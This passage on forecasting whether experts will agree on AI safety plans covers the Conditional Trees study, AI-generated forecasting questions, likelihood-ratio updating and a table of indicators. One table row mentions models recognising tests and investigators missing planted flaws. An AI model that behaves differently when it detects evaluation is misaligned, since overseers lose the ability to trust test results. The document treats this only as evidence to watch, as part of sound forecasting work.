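McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used a similar measure in *Conditional Trees* to find good questions about AI risk. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters for plausible events that would substantially change their estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100. They turned the interview answers into 75 precise questions, which eight superforecasters rated. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on two forecasting sites.

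The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, provided only 6.3% of the information that knowing the final answer would, and the most informative of the popular questions provided 0.28%.

The superforecasters mostly wanted to see concrete harm before changing their views. The experts also cared about harm, but gave more weight than the superforecasters did to advanced capabilities and to whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. The sample was small and consisted only of worried experts and fairly sceptical superforecasters. If the difference is real, better alignment results would do less to bring the groups together than researchers might hope.

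The same method would work with expert agreement on a plan as the final outcome. McCaslin and colleagues warn that it takes a lot of work and suggest that AI systems could write some of the questions. Dai and colleagues tested eight models on this, using price changes in 293 prediction markets. The best, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, only narrowly beat a baseline that used random dates. More capable models did better, so the models of late 2026 may be more useful. People can also contribute through Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series that includes four of the most informative questions from the interviews.

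### Indicators to watch

A forecaster can update an estimate with the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence. Suppose the estimate is 14% and support for one plan rises. If such a rise is twice as probable when agreement is coming as when it isn't, the odds double and the estimate rises to about 25%. Several reports about one incident should count as one piece of evidence.

Some events are hard to interpret, such as Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, which *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026) reported in September. Such a resignation makes it less likely that experts will soon approve any company's plan, but it could also help persuade other researchers that the danger is real, which is the kind of agreement Shah was forecasting.

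The table below concerns agreement on a specific plan before superintelligence exists. The directions are judgments, and nobody has yet tested them against outcomes.

| What to watch | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI capabilities keep arriving earlier than expert panels forecast | Down | Experts have less time |
| Governments or companies start a slowdown that outsiders can verify | Up | Experts have more time |
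| A developer publishes a plan for every stage up to superintelligence, with results that would stop the work | Up | Experts can't approve a plan that nobody has written |
| Rival developers and their critics accept the same stopping conditions | Strongly up | They have agreed in advance what the evidence will mean |
| A serious incident occurs that most experts blame on training methods, not poor security | Down at first | Experts agree more about the danger but trust existing plans less |
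| One safety method keeps working through several generations of models | Up | It is more likely to work on the next generation |
| Models recognise more tests, or investigators miss more planted flaws | Down | Sceptics have good reason to discount passed tests |
| More AI researchers can explain the main safety concerns | Slightly up | They need less time to judge new evidence |
| Support for one plan rises in two successive votes of a fixed, varied panel | Up | A single rise could be chance |
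| Support rises only among employees of frontier developers | Little change | Doubters may simply have left |
| Safety researchers resign and publicly reject their company's plan | Down | People who know the plan well do not support it |
| An open letter gathers many more signatures | Little change | The total doesn't show how many experts refused to sign |
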